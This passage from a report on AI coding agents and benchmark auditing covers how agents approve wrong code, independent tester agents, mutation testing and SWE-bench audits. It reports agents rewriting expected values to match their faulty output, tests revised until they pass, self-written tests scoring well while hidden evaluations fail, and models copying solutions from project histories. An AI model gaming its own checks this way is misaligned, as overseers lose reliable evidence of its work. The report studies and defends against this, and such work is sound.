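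### How agents come to approve wrong code

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. They used SimpleAgent, which only lets a model run Python and submit a program, and OpenHands, a general coding agent that can also edit files and browse the web. In 249 runs, the agent submitted a program that failed the benchmark's evaluation, and it had tested its work in all of them.

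To find out what went wrong, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the failed runs, drafted a set of categories and refined them in trials with model judges. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 then independently classified all 249 runs based on the task, the record of the agent's work, the submitted program, the reference solution and the evaluation results. Each judge could assign several categories to one run. All three chose identical categories for 104 runs. GPT-6 Astra classified the other 145 after receiving the judges' choices and reasons, with instructions not to simply follow the majority.

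| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 runs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Important cases or outputs were missing | 73.1% | The agent tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted grid |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | The agent took a symmetric matrix and correct rigid motion as proof that the whole calculation was right |
| Code and test shared an error | 28.5% | Both used the same wrong interpretation of a material property |
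| The agent adapted the test to the code | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | An untested change produced a negative total for permanent deformation |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The two most common problems occurred together in 137 runs. In these runs, the agent typically checked a few easy cases for properties that many wrong programs also have. Adapting a test to the code is the opposite of what the agent did with the constant α = 0.27, when it adjusted the code to match the tests.

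These percentages do not show that better coverage would have prevented 73 percent of the failures. Hamdi and colleagues did not classify successful runs, so we don't know how many of those also had missing cases. The judges knew that each program was wrong and which inputs exposed the error, which makes it easy to call a test inadequate.

The judges agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for missing cases and 0.73 for shared errors, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But the judges were models, and a human expert might classify the runs differently. The figure for shared errors is easier to verify than the one for missing cases, because a reader can look for the same mistake in the code and the test.

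### When tests follow the code instead of the task

In *Nexus*, a study of ordinary programming, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had the small model GPT-4.1 nano write tests from task descriptions, then examined the faulty tests by hand. On the six benchmarks with complete figures, between 80 and 91 percent of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. The model was much better at choosing what to test than at the oracle problem of working out the correct output.

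The Nexus system has four agents with different roles discuss the expected output of each test. A model then writes a trial program from the task description, and the system runs the tests on it. If a test fails, a model revises the expected output and tries again. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, Nexus with GPT-4.1 mini got 57.7 percent of the expected outputs right, compared with 46.3 percent for the best earlier method.

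Nexus improved accuracy on average, but its trial program can cause it to make a correct test wrong. In the gas example, a trial program without the minus sign would fail a test that correctly expects −2,000 joules, and Nexus might then change the expected value to 2,000.

Seeing faulty code can make a model worse at recognizing correct tests. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked four models whether assertions (the lines of a test that state the expected result) from tests for 24 Java projects were correct. GPT-4o mini recognized 60 percent of the correct assertions when it saw the correct code, but only 47 percent when it saw a faulty version. The other three models also did worse with faulty code, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

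GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 points when the researchers replaced descriptive names in developer-written tests, such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath`, with `test0` and `var0`. The model can infer from a descriptive name what the code is meant to do, so without one it has to rely more on what the code actually does. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the effect may be smaller in newer ones.

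In a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that models had written for Python tasks and, for each task, kept the one whose fault was hardest to detect. They then compared tests the model wrote in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as its own answer with tests it wrote in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

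Tests written in the new conversation detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written in the conversation that contained the faulty program. All five models showed this difference. In further comparisons, asking a model that saw the code to summarize it, reason step by step or check its own tests did not help. The resulting tests still had a detection rate 13 to 16 percentage points lower than tests written from the description alone.

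Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, probably because their expected outputs were right more often. Their inputs do not seem to have been better, since they were often the least likely to make the faulty and correct programs give different outputs. These tests still missed about three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find.

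The same thing happens with scientific libraries. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They kept only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version.

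Between 8 and 17 percent of the generated tests, depending on the library, required the faulty behavior, while only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. Most of the others either passed on both the faulty and corrected code or failed on both. In SciPy, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test required the default call to raise an error. The test passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed the fault.

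Part of this imbalance comes from the procedure, which gave the model up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the code under test. This encouraged the model to "correct" tests that had found real faults. Test-generation tools commonly discard tests that still fail, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for analysis and recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code.

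### Giving the tests to a separate agent

If seeing the code makes tests worse, one remedy is to have another agent write them without seeing it. Hamdi and colleagues tried this on FEM-Bench with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using each model as coder and as tester. Both agents read the task, but the tester could not see the coder's conversation or source code. It could run a compiled copy of the program, and it wrote tests from the task description and kept them for later versions. It sent the coder written comments and the names of failed tests, but not the test files. Only the tester could approve a program for submission.

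In one run, the task was to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. Fable's first program matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then tried other loads and grids, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which reduced the failures to four.

Astra next checked a metamorphic relation: if every point on the object's boundary moves by the same amount, every interior point must move by that amount too. One interior point did not. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then, as well as the benchmark's evaluation.

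The better pairing used Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester. Its estimated chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts, averaged over tasks, was 88.8 percent. For a task with c successes in five attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of three attempts that contain only successes:

c(c − 1)(c − 2) / 60

The pair succeeded every time on 15 of the 17 tasks, which score 1 each. It succeeded three times on another task, which scores 0.1, and once on the last, which scores 0. The average is 15.1/17, or 88.8 percent. With the roles reversed, the average was 84.7 percent. When the models wrote programs in a single response, the average was 79.4 percent for Fable and 68.8 percent for Astra.

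This exploratory experiment does not show how much of the gain came from separating the roles, because Hamdi and colleagues did not run Fable or Astra as a single agent with the same budget. Some of the improvement may come from being able to run and revise code. The best single agent in the study reached 78.8 percent, but it used a different model, Claude Opus 5.

The two models did slightly better with Astra coding and Fable testing than with the roles reversed, although Fable had earlier written more correct programs and Astra much better tests. The difference was only four wrong submissions out of 85, so it may be chance. It may also mean that writing tests in one response is a poor measure of how well a model tests a program it can run.

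The tester still approved 16 wrong programs in the 170 runs. Fifteen came from two tasks involving the Specht element, one on its formulas and the other on plate bending without helper code. Two models from different companies could therefore both miss errors in the same difficult calculation, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes while working separately.

### Choosing among several programs

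An agent can also write many programs for one task and use tests to choose among them. CodeT, a 2022 method from Microsoft researchers, has a model generate both the programs and the tests. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. It then picks a program from the highest-scoring group. The idea is that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

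That assumption fails when one mistake is especially common. Suppose a model writes five programs for the gas task, and three of them leave out the minus sign. It also writes seven tests. Four check that the work is positive for an expansion, two check that it is negative, and one checks that it is zero when the volume does not change.

| Group | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
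| No minus sign (wrong) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Minus sign (correct) | 2 | 3 | 6 |

CodeT would choose a wrong program. If the model makes this mistake 60 percent of the time, generating more programs and tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

The disagreement is still useful as a warning. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use disagreement between programs to set a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. Let E be the chance that a generated program is wrong on a typical input, and D the chance that two independently generated programs disagree on it. A disagreement requires an error in at least one of the two programs, so D can be at most 2E, and therefore

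E ≥ D/2

If 60 percent of the programs for the gas task lack the minus sign, two programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The formula then gives a lower bound of 24 percent for the share of wrong programs, well below the actual 60 percent. If every program lacked the minus sign, D would be zero, and so would the lower bound.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Disagreement between a model's programs for the same task identified about two-thirds of the cases in which the model had produced wrong programs, with no false alarms. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised the detection rate by eight percentage points.

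This method avoids false alarms only when each input has a single correct output. A tester using it on scientific code first has to allow for differences in rounding and conventions.

*SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes an agent that chooses between programs without needing expected outputs. The agent writes several candidates and has a model compare them in pairs, judging which better fulfils the task. It keeps the two best, improves them and compares again. It runs the code only to find and repair errors that stop the program.

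Zhang and Sun tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis and modeling tasks from four scientific fields. With GPT-4o, the agent solved 18.6 percent of the tasks when it compared candidates in pairs, 16.2 percent when the model scored each candidate separately, and 15.2 percent when the agent chose at random. Each figure is the average of only two runs, so the differences are uncertain. A version that could consult a scoring guide based on the correct program reached 21.1 percent, so information about the right answer helped more than comparing candidates in pairs.

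Unlike a vote, a pairwise comparison does not favor a mistake because many programs contain it. In the gas example, the model would see a program with the minus sign next to one without it and might reread the task. But it might also misread the task the same way the majority did. Choosing well also helps only if at least one candidate is correct. Zhang and Sun examined a sample of failed tasks and found that the agent had produced a correct program and then overlooked it in only about 16 percent of them.

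### When an agent keeps changing both its code and its tests

The risks increase when an agent works for many rounds and can rewrite its tests each time. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, an agent revised its game-playing program and the tests for it. The researchers then measured how well the program played in a hidden evaluation.

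Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the tests GPT-5.5 wrote, but lost every point in the hidden evaluation.

Part of this gap may have causes other than the tests. The hidden evaluation changed the games in ways the agents did not know about, such as by sometimes repeating the previous action. The agents also had to discover what good play looked like, whereas a scientific task often comes with an equation. The study is most relevant to open-ended discovery, where an agent has to work out what to measure.

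Guo and colleagues also derive a limit on what an agent can learn from its own evidence. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV is the largest difference between the probability of any observable result after a good change and its probability after a bad one. Suppose the agent sees only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95 percent of good changes and 90 percent of bad ones. TV is then 0.05. An agent that accepts every change that passes will reject 5 percent of the good changes and accept 90 percent of the bad ones, and these error rates add up to 95 percent. No other rule based on the same evidence can achieve a lower sum, so the agent needs better evidence.

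Two rules for restricting the agents' tests were compared with having no rule. One let the agents change their tests only by making them stricter, which doesn't necessarily make them more relevant. The other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On the game Breakout, both rules led to worse results than no rule for four of the six models.

The researchers' own method, SEAL, compares each new program with the previous one in a hidden test. If the new program does clearly worse, SEAL restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. On Breakout, all six models ended with better programs under SEAL than without it, and Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers revealed the hidden test's numerical scores to the agent, five of the six models did worse and the other did the same.

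SEAL's advantage over the agents' own tests was smaller when four models had the same number of attempts under each method. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the system used only the agents' own tests but restored the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with SEAL. Much of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from keeping a good version. A hidden test can also be wrong. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the score on the hidden test from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score on the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

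### When self-generated tests help

Letting agents run and test their code is still worthwhile. In FEM-Bench, all six models wrote correct programs more often with SimpleAgent than in a single response, by 2 to 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, rising from 32.9 to 65.9 percent. On a task about vibrations in a bar, the model went from no successes to five out of five. These figures do not separate the effect of the agent's tests from the effect of seeing error messages. Results with OpenHands were mixed, and Kimi K3 fell from 62.4 to 52.9 percent, partly because some of its runs used up their budget.

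Tests are most useful when their expected values come from somewhere other than the code being tested. An agent can use an exact solution, a conservation law or a trusted program, and it should record the source of each value. A person can then check those sources without reading the whole program. In the gas example, a reviewer who saw "expansion, expected work on the gas: +2,000 joules" could spot the error quickly.

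It is better to write tests from the task description before writing any code, or to have another agent write them in a separate conversation. The agent should keep a failing test until it can explain the failure from the task or the theory. The system should submit exactly the version that passed the final tests. SimpleAgent checked only that the last run had ended without an error, and it accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its code after testing.

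Tests that compare a program with its own current behavior are useful if that behavior is known to be correct. For instance, an agent that has to make a trusted simulation faster can record the simulation's outputs first and then check that they stay the same within a tolerance. The same tests would be harmful if the task were to find out whether the simulation is right.

A benchmark designer can let agents write as many tests as they like but should base the score on held-out tests with independently checked answers. The agents' tests can still reveal problems with the benchmark. If several agents expect the opposite sign from the reference solution, they may all have made the same mistake, or the task description may leave the sign convention unclear. The designer should reread the task before counting the agents' programs as wrong.

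## Testing the tests before any model is scored

A designer can find many faulty tests by running them on programs known to be correct or incorrect. A test that fails a correct program or passes an incorrect one needs repair. The designer runs the tests on the reference solution first, because there is little point in planting faults in a solution that fails its own tests.

| Step | What it can reveal |
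|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference solution on its own tests | Broken tests, missing files, a faulty setup |
| 2. Run several correct solutions written in different ways | False rejections |
| 3. Run mutants and plausible wrong programs | False acceptances |
| 4. Repeat the runs with other library versions and random seeds | Verdicts that depend on the environment or on chance |
| 5. Have a specialist work out the expected results from the task alone | Errors in the reference, missing conventions |
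| 6. Log every change and regrade old answers | The effect of each repair on the scores |

### Running the reference solution

The first check is to run each task's reference solution against its tests. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for a benchmark of 113 programming tasks in less than an hour, for under a dollar. Every reference solution failed at first, and Kim traced this to the rented machine, which lacked a plugin the grading software needed. With the plugin installed, four reference solutions still failed, even when Kim reran each one alone. Kim could not tell whether those tasks were faulty, their tests were unreliable or the software environment had changed since the benchmark's release.

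A benchmark can also pass this check on its designer's machine and fail it elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its evaluations use only the 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems.

### Running other correct solutions

The reference solution passing the tests is almost no evidence that other valid solutions will pass. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of bug fixes from public Python projects, is prone to rejecting valid solutions because it reuses tests that developers wrote for their own fixes.

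One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions that name. A solution that reads type hints correctly but calls its function something else fails before the tests check its behavior. Running the tests on one working solution written from the description alone would probably have exposed the fault.

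Experts had already reviewed this task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems, which OpenAI kept after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the subset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every issue they raised.

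The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests covered behavior that the description left out. One of these came from a change to SymPy that fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

A designer needs more alternative solutions when the valid approach that a test rejects is rare. If a test rejects a fifth of valid approaches, five solutions chosen at random will all pass about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and the designer will miss the fault. Deliberately different solutions work better. For a scientific task, the first could use a different numerical method, the second a different library, and the third the opposite choice for every convention the task leaves open. An agent can write them, but when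 one fails, a person has to find out whether the solution or the test is wrong.

### Mutation testing

A designer can look for false acceptances by planting faults in the reference solution and running the tests on each faulty copy, called a mutant. Software can produce thousands of mutants by changing one symbol at a time. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

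Take a program for the pull of an elastic rope. The rope has length L and stiffness k, and it pulls only when its ends are farther apart than L:

F = k(x − L) if x > L, otherwise 0

The first test uses k = 10, L = 2 and x = 3, for which the force is 10. The designer then adds two tests with the same rope, one with x = 5, for which the force is 30, and one with x = 1, for which it is 0.

| Change to the program | First test alone | All three tests |
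|---|---|---|
| x > L becomes x < L | detected | detected |
| x − L becomes x + L | detected | detected |
| k times (x − L) becomes k divided by (x − L) | missed | detected |
| "otherwise 0" becomes "otherwise 1" | missed | detected |
| x > L becomes x ≥ L | missed | missed |

The first test misses the division because x − L is 1, and dividing by 1 gives the same result as multiplying by it. It misses the fourth mutant because it doesn't include a slack rope. The score is 2 out of 5, or 40 percent, and the two extra tests raise it to 80 percent.

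No test can catch the last mutant. It differs from the original only at x = L, where k(x − L) is zero anyway. A mutant that behaves like the original on every input is an *equivalent mutant*, and it should not count against the tests:

mutation score = detected mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

With the equivalent mutant removed, the three tests score 4 out of 4. On a real program, somebody has to read the surviving mutants to decide which are equivalent, since no algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant.

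*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports a mutation score for a benchmark of 185 short Python tasks. The tests caught 3,311 of 4,008 generated mutants, or 82.6 percent. The researchers did not check for equivalent mutants, so the true score is at least that high. If half of the 684 clear survivors were equivalent, the score would be 90.3 percent. The hidden tests, which alone determine a model's grade, caught 2,999 mutants, or 74.8 percent.

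The same tests run 98.5 percent of the statements in the reference solutions. This figure, called coverage, is easier to obtain than a mutation score, but it only measures how much of the code ran. A test that runs every statement without checking the result has full coverage and a mutation score near zero.

Many mutants of numerical code survive the tests but are harmless in practice, such as one that runs an extra iteration after a solver has converged. If a surviving mutant changes the answer enough to matter to a scientist, the tolerance is too loose or the tests lack an input that would expose it.

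*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) recommends the method to astronomers and other scientists, particularly when one agent writes both the code and its tests. Barnes prefers the name "falsification test" because the designer chooses the faults deliberately. The paper also cites evidence that language models produce mutants closer to real bugs than fixed rules do.

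### When the mutation test is itself at fault

Liu and colleagues used mutation to test the oracle for their heat-equation program. The oracle uses two exact solutions to separate implementation error from discretisation error. It bases its verdict on 25 checks and computes the reference values itself rather than relying on anything the program reports about its own accuracy.

The researchers made ten faulty versions of the program, each with a defect common in this kind of code, and three harmless variants that should still pass the tests.

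At first the oracle detected only six of the ten planted defects. Three of the four misses were caused by errors in the mutation harness, the software that plants the defects and runs the checks. A harness can, for instance, plant a defect in a file that never runs, in which case the oracle correctly accepts the program. Judging the oracle by the first count would have meant wrongly blaming it for all four misses.

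The fourth miss was a real gap in the oracle. One faulty version had silently switched from double to single precision, which keeps about 7 significant digits instead of 16. The oracle based its tolerance on the precision of the output, so it tested less precise programs more leniently. Liu and colleagues fixed this by basing the tolerance on the precision the task requires. The oracle then rejected all ten faulty versions and passed all three variants.

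The oracle was repaired using these ten faults, so the final count does not show how well it would detect others. Even if the ten had been a fresh random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72 percent. A designer should hold some faults back and test the oracle on them once, after the last repair.

### Plausible wrong programs

Small edits to a correct program rarely produce a wrong method. For example, a program for the rope that rounds every length to a whole metre passes all three tests, because they use only whole numbers. A tool that changes one symbol at a time would be unlikely to create this program. A designer therefore also needs wrong programs of the kind that people and models write.

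EvalPlus, published in 2023, was an early demonstration on HumanEval, the 164 short Python problems mentioned earlier. As Siddeeq and colleagues summarize, EvalPlus had a language model suggest inputs and then varied them automatically while keeping their type, so a list of numbers, for example, stayed a list of numbers. Plausible but wrong programs that had passed the original tests failed on the new inputs. EvalPlus also found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference answers, affecting 11 percent of the problems. Adding inputs would not have fixed these defects, because a wrong reference answer gives wrong expected outputs for the new inputs too.

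In Siddeeq and colleagues' own benchmark, an author who had not written the tasks tried to break the tests by hand and, for 59 of the first 138 tasks, produced an incorrect program that passed. The same author also found 28 tasks whose tests required something the description did not state, and seven whose reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests.

Programming contests are another source of realistic mistakes. On the site Codeforces, participants look for inputs that break other people's programs. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 such inputs for 5,578 problems, along with the code of 2,196 submissions that the inputs break. These inputs are valuable because they can expose mistakes missed by the many tests the site already runs on each submission.

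Scientific fields have no comparable archive, so a designer has to build one. FEM-Bench's faulty versions are one example to follow. Good candidates to include are a formula with one term missing, the textbook version of an equation that the task modifies, a program that always returns zero, and wrong answers from earlier models.

An input that breaks a program counts against it only if the task allows that input. A function for square roots of positive numbers does not need to handle −4. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), which uses agents to look for mistakes in official verdicts, therefore separately requires that an input be legal.

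### Filtering tests that an agent has written

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had to filter tests on a much larger scale. Each of its 200 tasks gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. Another agent, which could read the source code, wrote the tests by running the original program and recording what it did. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, too many for people to read.

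Yang and colleagues used two automatic filters to decide which tests to keep. A test had to pass every time on the original program, which removed tests with wrong expectations and tests of random behavior. It also had to fail on a dummy program that was trivially incorrect. While the agent was writing the tests, another tool flagged weak checks, such as those that looked only at whether the program exited normally, and the agent revised them. On average, a dummy passed 18.5 percent of the tests written without this tool and 3.7 percent of those written with it. The second filter then removed the tests that a dummy still passed.

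A test can pass both filters and still be weak. In one task, the original is DuckDB, a database program. One test loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, asks for everyone above 150, and checks that Bob appears and Alice does not. The dummy fails this test, but a program that confuses "above 150" with "150 or above" passes, because nobody in the table has exactly 150. Running the test on a mutant with that error would have revealed the gap.

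The first filter can also let through tests that are too strict. The original program gives the same last digits every time on the same machine, so a test that checks for those exact digits passes every repetition. A correct program that adds numbers in a different order would still fail that test. Yang and colleagues consider any repeatable output fair to test, since the agent can run the original and see it. They identified five tasks where output might depend on such details and found no test that required them.

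Sources disagree on whether an agent can reasonably discover all the tested behavior. Yang and colleagues report that no test uses a command missing from the documentation. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests use two commands of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, that are missing from the agent's documentation. If the post is right, Yang and colleagues' audit missed at least these two commands. No model had completely solved a task when the benchmark launched, though according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved one a week later.

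For scientific code, the larger problem is that tests recorded from a program preserve its errors, as already noted for agents' own tests. If somebody had recorded tests from the landslide solver before Liu and colleagues repaired it, the repaired version could have failed those tests wherever the old one erased cells.

### Other library versions, seeds and time limits

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Before release, its designers had checked it using human reviewers, language models and attempts to cheat the tests. The audit still led to repairs in 28 tasks, some of which had more than one problem. In 12, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version or a web page. In 16, the instructions didn't match the tests. Eight had problems with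 the environment, including too little memory or time.

Rerunning the reference solution was the most dependable way to find outside changes. When Buchanan and colleagues had cheaper language models label the defects, the models agreed poorly on which tasks were affected by such changes. Besides storing the library versions, a designer should therefore rerun the reference solutions on a schedule and try newer versions to see which tests are fragile.

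A test whose result depends on the random seed needs more runs than people tend to do. If the test wrongly fails a correct program 5 percent of the time, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of showing at least one failure, and about 60 runs raise that chance to 95 percent.

Time limits are also part of the test. Where Buchanan and colleagues had to repair resources, they aimed for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This keeps correct programs from failing by a narrow margin, but an agent may still not have enough time to find the solution. Two agent systems using GPT-5.4 differed by 20 percentage points under the standard time limit, and the gap closed when both got more time. With only the standard scores, readers could have mistaken the slower system for a less capable one.

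### Expert review

These runs cannot reveal a scientific error in the reference solution if every alternative solution repeats it. A specialist should therefore derive the expected results from the task description before seeing the reference code.

OpenAI's second audit shows how much the result depends on who reviews the tasks. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, the company recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and requires longer pieces of work. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

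An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two reviews. In one review, agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The engineers formed a first opinion on their own but could then consult the automatic analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent.

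The reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the total could be higher.

A top score of 80.3 percent means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and in other cases a model may have guessed the unstated requirement or known the published fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

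Agents can help decide which tasks people should read first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, which looks for hidden dependencies, gaps in the description and weak grading. Buchanan and colleagues' figures imply that their own agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. These figures overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents' reports helped determine which tasks were repaired. Even so, the agents missed eight tasks that needed repair and flagged 15 that the maintainers did not change.

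### Choosing tasks by whether models solve them

OpenAI's February audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct work, but it means the 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 problems audited. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the full 500-problem benchmark, and the audit did not check the 362 problems outside its sample.

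An audit of only the tasks a model fails will find few lenient tests, because models usually pass tasks with lenient tests. Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks with sound tests, 10 whose tests reject every solution and 10 whose tests accept every solution. An agent correctly solves 70 percent of each group. It passes 56 of the sound tasks and all 10 lenient ones, so it scores 66 percent. Its 34 failures include all 10 tasks with overly strict tests and none with lenient tests. The overly strict tests therefore make up 29 percent of the audited tasks but only 10 percent of the benchmark. After they are repaired, the agent passes seven more tasks and scores 73 percent. Because it correctly solved 70 percent, its score has gone from 4 points too low to 3 points too high.

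Choosing benchmark tasks by whether a model solves them can distort comparisons between models, even when every test is sound. For example, models A and B might each solve 50 of 100 tasks, with 25 solved by both. If a designer who wants a harder benchmark removes every task that A solves, A scores zero on the remaining 50 and B scores 50 percent, although they did equally well on the full set.

Removing tasks that no model solves is also risky, since some will be sound but difficult. Solving a task doesn't prove that it is fair, either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

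The remedy is to review a random sample of tasks, including solved ones, and report the results separately from any audit of failed tasks. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 3 defective tasks in a random 30, the true share of defective tasks could plausibly be between about 3 and 26 percent.

### Logging changes and regrading

Each repair can introduce a new error, so the log should record what changed, why, and which old answers now get a different verdict. Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 stored programs with the tests from before and after their audit, and the verdict changed for 170. Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The average pass rate therefore barely moved, from 91.0 to 91.2 percent, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

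Readers can also use a log to see when repairs favor one side. Liu and colleagues corrected the grader for their job-submission comparison five times, and every correction removed a penalty on shell scripts, the format only the rival agent used. They then tried the grader on 11 submissions known to be bad and 6 known to be good. It rejected all 11 bad ones and accepted 5 of the 6 good ones. The one it wrongly rejected contained a text file that described forbidden actions to warn against them.

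Scores from before and after a repair need different version numbers. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench, some scores rose by more than 10 percentage points and some agents changed rank by up to three places, although the overall order stayed similar.

### What to publish beside the score

| Item | Details that make it useful |
|---|---|
| Known defects | The tasks affected, whether each defect rejects correct work or accepts wrong work, and the version that repairs it |
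| Mutation results | The number of mutants, how many the scoring tests caught, and how many survivors somebody read and found equivalent |
| Share of expert-checked tasks | How many tasks a specialist solved from the description, how many a specialist only read, and how the designer chose them |
| Repeated-run variation | The score of each run, with the time limit, library versions and seeds |

The mutation results should cover the hidden tests, since those decide the grade. In *CodeAssay*, the mutation score for all tests is almost eight points higher than the score for the hidden ones. The word "reviewed" can also describe very different amounts of expert checking. On SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter screened all 731 tasks, but engineers examined only 39 percent of them.

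Repeated runs show only part of the uncertainty. Suppose an agent scores 58, 60, 62, 64 and 66 percent in five runs of the same 50 tasks. The average is 62 percent, with a standard error of 1.4 points. This standard error describes how much the average would vary if the agent repeated the five runs on the same tasks. If the tasks are meant to represent a larger field of science, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of up to about 7 points, which only more tasks can reduce.
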